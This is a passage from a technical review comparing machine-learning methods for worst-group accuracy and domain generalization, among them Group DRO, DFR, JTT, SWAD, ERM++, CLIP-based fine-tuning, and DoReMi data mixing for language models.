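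The researchers deliberately made the task hard. Eight of the nine training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each rare group, and the networks started from random weights. They also gave DFR no held-out set, so that every method used the same data. On the 800-image sets, DFR retrained the last layer on 32 of the original training images. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little.

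The ninth set, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, shows how much this mattered. DFR could use 372 of the images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of those correctly. DFR raised the mean group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, while Group DRO reached 79.2%.

The features probably mattered too, since a network trained from scratch on 800 images may not have learned the ones it needs, and a new last layer can't add them. Group DRO updates every layer, which the researchers think helped. But they applied it to networks that ERM had already trained, often to a loss near zero, which put it at a disadvantage.

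Validation was unreliable for both methods because each rare group had only two validation images in most of the sets. A model with 60% accuracy on a group will classify both images correctly 36% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy will do so 64% of the time, so the worse model can easily look as good or better.

The study suggests that Group DRO works better than DFR when rare examples are extremely scarce and none can be spared for retraining. It therefore doesn't overturn the earlier results for DFR with a proper held-out set. Group DRO was slow to train, whereas DFR needed only a few passes over the data, but with so few images even the longest Group DRO runs took less than two hours.

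### When nobody has labelled the groups

Just Train Twice (JTT) is meant to find the rare groups without group labels. It first trains a network briefly with ERM and collects the training examples that the network misclassifies. If the network relies on a spurious feature, these should mostly be examples where that feature points to the wrong class. JTT then trains a second network on data in which those examples are repeated many times.

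JTT brought little benefit in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. It averaged 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for sampling classes equally, which requires training only one network. JTT also still needed group labels for validation. When the researchers instead chose models by average accuracy, its score fell by 19.7 points, more than ERM's did.

Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst class can replace those validation labels when choosing a model. Across their 12 datasets, stopping training by this measure gave worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 10.2 points below when stopping by overall accuracy. On CheXpert, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points. So most of the drop in accuracy that Idrissi and colleagues saw without group labels may come from using average accuracy to choose the model.

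Group labels can still matter a great deal in training. On CelebA, Group DRO reached 89.0% with group labels and 68.3% when it could use only class labels, though part of that gap exists because the model trained with group labels was selected in a more favourable way.

### When the group labels are wrong or incomplete

Inferring the labels automatically is risky. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* grouped images by which parts of the network or image had most influenced each prediction, and obtained usable labels for only five of the nine training sets. On one version of Camelyon17, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with the true labels and 38.6% with the inferred ones, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. On a set of smiling faces, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true labels and 40.8% with the inferred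 ones, although only a fifth of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there. Chance in model selection probably explains part of both differences.

A different problem arises when the labels are correct but leave out a group that matters. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any population has at least one group whose omission means that either ERM already solves the incomplete Group DRO problem, or some solution to that problem has a higher loss on the omitted group than ERM does.

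Suppose Group DRO includes only the first of two groups and finds a model with a lower loss there than ERM's. ERM has the lowest average loss by definition, so this model must have a higher loss than ERM's on the second group. With more than two groups, the theorem doesn't imply that every omitted group has a higher loss.

Partial labels were still much better than none. When Group DRO was trained with labels for only one attribute, its accuracy on the worst of all the groups in CivilComments was between 62.9% and 66.7%, depending on which identity was labelled, compared with 48.0% for ERM. On CheXpert, it was about 70% with labels for either race or gender, compared with 41.7% for ERM. Much of this gain probably comes from balancing the classes, since retraining the last layer on balanced classes gave 61.5% to 63.1% on CivilComments and about 71% on CheXpert.

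Gourabathina and colleagues also propose a method that needs no group labels. It makes a small correction to an ERM model's outputs, based on held-out examples where the model gave the correct label a low probability. It reached 90.1% on Waterbirds, close to the best results with group labels, but only 69.7% on MultiNLI, where Group DRO with group labels scores 76% to 78%.

### The cost in average accuracy

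Methods that aim to raise worst-group accuracy usually lower average accuracy. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, Group DRO's average was 1.4 to 4.6 points below ERM's, and DFR's was 0.7 to 4.9 points below ERM's. Gourabathina and colleagues report a larger drop in average accuracy on CheXpert, from 88.6% for ERM to 80.9% for Group DRO.

Whether Group DRO raises or lowers average accuracy, and by how much, depends on how the average weights the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues weight the groups in Waterbirds by their shares of the training data, in which birds on the "wrong" background are rare, and find that Group DRO scores 4.6 points below ERM. Yang and colleagues average over the test images, where such birds are much more common, and find that Group DRO scores 4.7 points above ERM.

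Group DRO's positive predictions were also wrong more often than ERM's. On CelebA, 76.4% of the people whom ERM labelled blond were blond, compared with 61.5% for Group DRO. On CivilComments, 57.8% of the comments that ERM flagged were toxic, compared with 49.6% for Group DRO. DFR and weighting by group size had a similar effect on CelebA, where 63.2% of the people each method labelled blond were blond. Across the models in the benchmark, higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower precision and less reliable confidence scores.

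On CelebA, Group DRO trades overall accuracy for accuracy on blond men, who make up about 9 in every 1,000 training images. By Kirichenko and colleagues' figures, for every 1,000 people it classifies about 4 more blond men correctly than ERM does, but misclassifies about 28 more of the other people. Group DRO is the better choice only if an error on a blond man is at least seven or eight times as bad as an error on anyone else.

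## Has large-scale pretraining changed the comparison?

Since 2021, better training recipes and better pretrained networks have raised ERM's accuracy on new domains by more than the gaps between ERM, Group DRO and DANN. These improvements don't depend on domain labels. CORAL, which had the highest average in DomainBed, keeps little or none of its lead over ERM when both methods get the same improvements. The studies of stronger recipes and web-scale pretraining described here did not retrain Group DRO or DANN, so the ranking of these two methods with such improvements is unknown.

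### Averaging the weights during training

A network's weights keep changing during fine-tuning, even after the loss has levelled off. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the weights from every training step, starting when the loss on held-out images from the training domains first stops falling. It stops averaging once that loss stays 20% to 30% higher. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than an ERM model.

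One proposed explanation for the benefit of averaging weights is that it finds flatter minima, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. Suppose the training loss depends on one weight $\theta$ and is $10(\theta-1)^2$ near a sharp minimum and $(\theta-1)^2$ near a flat one. If the minimum shifts from 1 to 1.3 in a new domain, keeping $\theta=1$ gives a loss of 0.9 in the sharp case and 0.09 in the flat one. On PACS, ERM tended to stop near the edge of a flat region, while the averaged weights lay near its centre.

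They also prove a bound on the error in a new domain that depends on flatness, but it is too loose to guarantee anything. One of its terms grows with the number of weights. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and the 10,000 images of PACS, that term alone is about 40 even under generous assumptions, while the loss can't exceed 1.

The experiments are more convincing. On PACS, averaging raised accuracy on new domains from 85.3% to 87.1%, while CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, lowered it to 83.8%. Both methods improved accuracy on the training domains, to 97.7% and 97.6% respectively, so validation on those domains would have shown almost no difference between them.

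Flatness may not be the only reason weight averaging helps. SAM, a training method designed to seek flat minima directly, made no significant difference on PACS and scored below ERM on Terra Incognita. Averaged weights also behave somewhat like an ensemble of networks and stay closer to the pretrained weights.

### A better-tuned ERM

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept ERM's loss function and improved almost everything around it. DomainBed had tuned settings such as the learning rate and the L2 penalty. ERM++ leaves those at their default values and changes other parts of the recipe:

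- It trains until accuracy on held-out images from the training domains stops improving, lowers the learning rate and continues, up to four times as long as DomainBed.
- It then retrains on all the images from the training domains, including the fifth that DomainBed sets aside for validation.
- It starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained with AugMix instead of the usual ImageNet weights.
- It averages the weights during training.
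- It trains the new last layer alone for a few hundred steps before updating the rest, so that large early gradients don't damage the pretrained features.
- It lets the network's normalisation layers adapt to each training batch.

The table gives average accuracy on the five larger DomainBed datasets, in per cent. All the methods use a ResNet-50.

| Method | Uses domain labels in its loss | Accuracy on new domains |
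|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 60.7 |
| DANN | Yes | 62.6 |
| ERM, DomainBed's run | No | 63.3 |
| ERM, run by Cha and colleagues | No | 64.2 |
| CORAL | Yes | 64.5 |
| ERM with SWAD | No | 66.9 |
| CORAL with SWAD | Yes | 67.3 |
| ERM++ | No | 68.9 |

ERM++ gains 4.7 points over the stronger of the two ERM runs, and SWAD gains 2.7. In DomainBed, CORAL led ERM by just over one point, while DANN and Group DRO trailed ERM by 0.7 and 2.6 points. Weight averaging contributes most to ERM++, because removing it lowers accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 1.3 for the AugMix weights and 1.2 for retraining on all the images. With the usual ImageNet weights, ERM++ still reaches 67.6%, so the better starting network explains only part of its lead.

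Some of the difference between the two ERM runs comes from training time. Cha and colleagues found that DomainBed's 5,000 steps were too few on DomainNet, and tripling them raised ERM's accuracy from 40.9% to 44.0%. This makes it more plausible that Group DRO also needed more steps on DomainNet, but neither study ran it for longer.

Teterwak and colleagues also found that the choice of starting network can matter more than the choice of training method, and that a network's ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy it will lead to on new domains. Starting from one ResNet-50 with 80.4% ImageNet accuracy gave only 62.3% on new domains, while starting from the AugMix network, with 79.0% on ImageNet, gave 68.4%. This counts against Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suggestion that accuracy on new domains depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy.

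### Do domain labels still add anything?

CORAL with SWAD is the only combination here that adds a domain-aware loss to a stronger recipe. It beat ERM with SWAD by 0.4 points on average, which is about a third of CORAL's lead over ERM without SWAD. Its largest gain was 1.0 point on Terra Incognita, and it did slightly worse than ERM with SWAD on VLCS. Cha and colleagues ran CORAL with default settings, so better tuning might have increased its lead.

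The additions tested on top of ERM++ do not use domain labels in their loss. One of them, MIRO, penalises the network for losing information that the pretrained features contained. It added 1.7 points to ordinary ERM but only 0.5 to ERM++, raising it from 68.9% to 69.4%. Methods that correct the same weakness tend to overlap, so an improvement over a weak baseline can largely disappear over a strong one. Whether DANN's gain on VLCS would shrink in the same way is untested, since the *ERM++* comparison reuses DomainBed's old DANN score.

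### Starting from images and captions collected from the web

Many newer methods start from CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar features. It can then classify images without further training, by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

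In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open version of CLIP with ERM, CORAL and several newer methods on the same five datasets. They also measured how similar each test image's features were to those of its correct label before fine-tuning, to separate images pretraining had already taught the network to recognise from those it had learned poorly.

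| Method | All images | Well-learned images | Poorly learned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

ERM, which fine-tuned the pretrained network on the training domains, scored six points below that network. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on wildlife photographs but lowered it on the other four datasets, apparently by overwriting useful features. CLIPood, the best single method, averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and uses CLIP's text features to keep the outputs from drifting too far. It beat ERM by 12.6 points.

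CORAL went from leading ERM to trailing it by half a point. It lost about two points on PACS and OfficeHome and gained slightly on the others. The researchers used recommended settings for each method rather than searching for the best ones, so the half-point difference doesn't show that CORAL is worse. This choice may also have lowered ERM's scores, since settings that suit a ResNet-50 can be too aggressive for CLIP.

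Every method did much worse on the poorly learned images. Some of these images are harder, for example because the object is small, but a network also trained on the test domain still got 75.8% of them right. CLIPood scored 18.7 points lower than that network. About two-thirds of this gap comes from Terra Incognita, whose wildlife-camera photographs look least like ordinary web pictures. On the poorly learned images in Terra Incognita, CLIPood scored 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for the network also trained on the test domain.

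### Were the test styles in the pretraining data?

In DomainBed, sketches count as an unseen domain if the fine-tuning data contain none, even though a network pretrained on web images has probably already been trained on millions of drawings. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for images from each benchmark. They found near-exact copies of about 8% of the OfficeHome images they checked, 9% of those from PACS and 7.5% of those from DomainNet. They found none from VLCS, Terra Incognita or two WILDS datasets, one of satellite images and one of tumour patches.

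Removing copies doesn't solve the problem, because the collection still contains other pictures in the same style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore removed whole styles. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous cases. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them with a strict threshold to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

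They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images with different contents. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from ImageNet and DomainNet, after the researchers removed test images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

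Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. On the original test sets, which contain some images of the wrong style, it fell from 40.7% to 22.0%. The last row is the best evidence that the missing renditions caused the drop. A random sample of web images differs from the natural set in several ways, including its many ambiguous images, but here the researchers only replaced some natural images with renditions, which restored accuracy. The drop was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing styles.

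CLIP's high scores on sketches and paintings are therefore mostly evidence that it has learned from such pictures. That makes these benchmarks poor tests of generalisation to an unseen domain, but CLIP is still useful for classifying sketches because of its training on many of them. Classifying slides stained at a new hospital may benefit less from that training, because the web may contain few similar slides.

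Pretraining can help even on tumour patches from WILDS, where Teterwak and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP scored 55.3%, barely better than guessing. After fine-tuning with ERM++, CLIP reached 93.7% on unseen hospitals and DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million curated images without captions, reached 95.9%, compared with 89.4% for the AugMix ResNet-50. The pretraining data may not explain the whole gain, because the networks also differ in architecture, but test images copied into the pretraining data can't explain it.

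Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not compare methods for new domains, so their experiment does not show whether DANN or Group DRO would do better when starting from a CLIP network pretrained without renditions. Starting from such a network would be a fairer test of these methods than fine-tuning an ordinary CLIP network on PACS.

### Adversarial training with pretrained networks

The clearest recent test of domain-adversarial training is the 2026 benchmark of models that combine video, sound and other inputs. In every setting with several training domains, the gradient-reversal method JAT had a higher average accuracy than ERM on unseen domains, though ERM did better on some individual test domains. For action recognition, both methods started from video and audio networks pretrained on large collections of clips.

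*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* also reports the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on the test domain, which shows how much of the gap JAT closed. With video and sound, JAT raised accuracy in a new kitchen from 59.8% to 63.0%, against 71.1% for the model trained there, closing 28% of the gap. For actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, against 92.8%, closing only 3%. For motor faults, where the networks were small and had no large-scale pretraining, JAT gained one point. These results show that adversarial training can still help a pretrained network a little, but not that pretraining makes it more useful.

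### Choosing the data mix for a language model

In language modelling, Group DRO has found a different use, which is deciding how much of each kind of text to train on. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, applied it to the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and scientific papers. Each source is a group. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the Pile's default mix.
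2. Train a second small model with Group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model on each source, and average the group weights over the whole run.
3. Use those average weights as the data mix for ordinary training of a much larger model.

Subtracting the reference loss keeps hard sources from taking all the weight, the same remedy that Oren and colleagues used for hard topics. The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one 8 billion. Compared with the default mix, the new mix raised average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks by 6.5 points, and the large model reached the default mix's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Perplexity also fell on all 22 sources, although most got less weight. General web text rose from 11% of the mix to 61%. The five tasks weren't used to choose the mix, but all 22 sources were in training,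 so this isn't a test on an unseen domain.

Later results are less favourable. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports that DoReMi weights improved perplexity by 2.6% over the Pile's default mix when computed for the model being trained, but brought no benefit when taken from another model. Xie and colleagues had already found that the weights changed with model size. With a small model of 1 billion parameters, the largest increase in weight went to a different collection of web pages.

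In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi with a simpler baseline that gives every source an equal share of the training data. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of two to seven sources. DoReMi beat equal shares on three combinations, lowering average perplexity by at most 0.4 points. On the other three, it was worse by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points. None of the five existing methods they tested, including a plain grid search, beat equal shares on all six combinations.

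Their analysis suggests a reason. DoReMi's update in effect assumes that training on one source lowers the loss on that source only, whereas training on web pages, for example, can also lower the loss on Wikipedia. Their own method estimates these cross-effects during training and beat equal shares on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average. Their models were far smaller than DoReMi's 8-billion-parameter model, so the comparison doesn't refute the original result. But the original gain was over a mix that the Pile's creators had chosen by rules of thumb, and equal shares might have achieved some of that gain. The comparison between Group DRO and equal sampling of groups on image data raised the same doubt.

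### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians. The groups were nine types of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and some were rare. In the three smaller models, standard Group DRO produced lower F1 scores than ordinary fine-tuning, by 1.9 points on average for the nine types and 1.6 for their subtypes.

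STaR-DRO bases the group weights on each group's loss over many batches, so one unlucky batch has little effect. It gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult and never lowers the others below their normal weight. Its average F1 score was 1.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than with standard Group DRO. The 448 training messages and 752 test messages all came from one health system in Connecticut, and the same types of communication appear in both sets. The gain therefore concerns rare groups, as on CivilComments, and is little evidence of how the method would perform on messages from another hospital.

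Groups can also be defined by how often a model solves each problem. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on about 14,000 mathematics problems grouped this way, and regrouped the problems as the model improved. The baseline was GRPO, a standard method in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from how each attempt scored relative to the others.

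One method gives more weight to problems in groups with a high loss. The other keeps the weights equal but makes more attempts at some problems and fewer at others, with the same average of four. The table gives results for three sizes of the Qwen3 model. "Solved" is the percentage of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. The GPQA columns give average accuracy per attempt on difficult science questions.

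| Model size | Solved: GRPO | Solved: reweighted | Solved: more attempts | GPQA: GRPO | GPQA: reweighted | GPQA: more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 35.5 | 40.9 | 38.5 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 43.3 |

Both methods beat GRPO at every size. GPQA is the closest benchmark here to an unseen domain, because the training problems are all mathematics. The gains on it are smaller but consistent, at 1.1 to 5.3 points. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the table includes no estimate of variation between runs.

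The reweighting works more like a curriculum that follows the model's progress than like protection for the worst group in the usual sense. If all four attempts at a problem fail, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, however much weight it has. If one attempt succeeds, it scores well above the average and the model can learn from it. In the experiments, most of the weight went to problems that the model had about a 60% to 90% chance of solving at least once in eight attempts. Panaganti and colleagues compared the method with GRPO but not with a simple rule that favours problems of medium difficulty, which might achieve much of the same gain.
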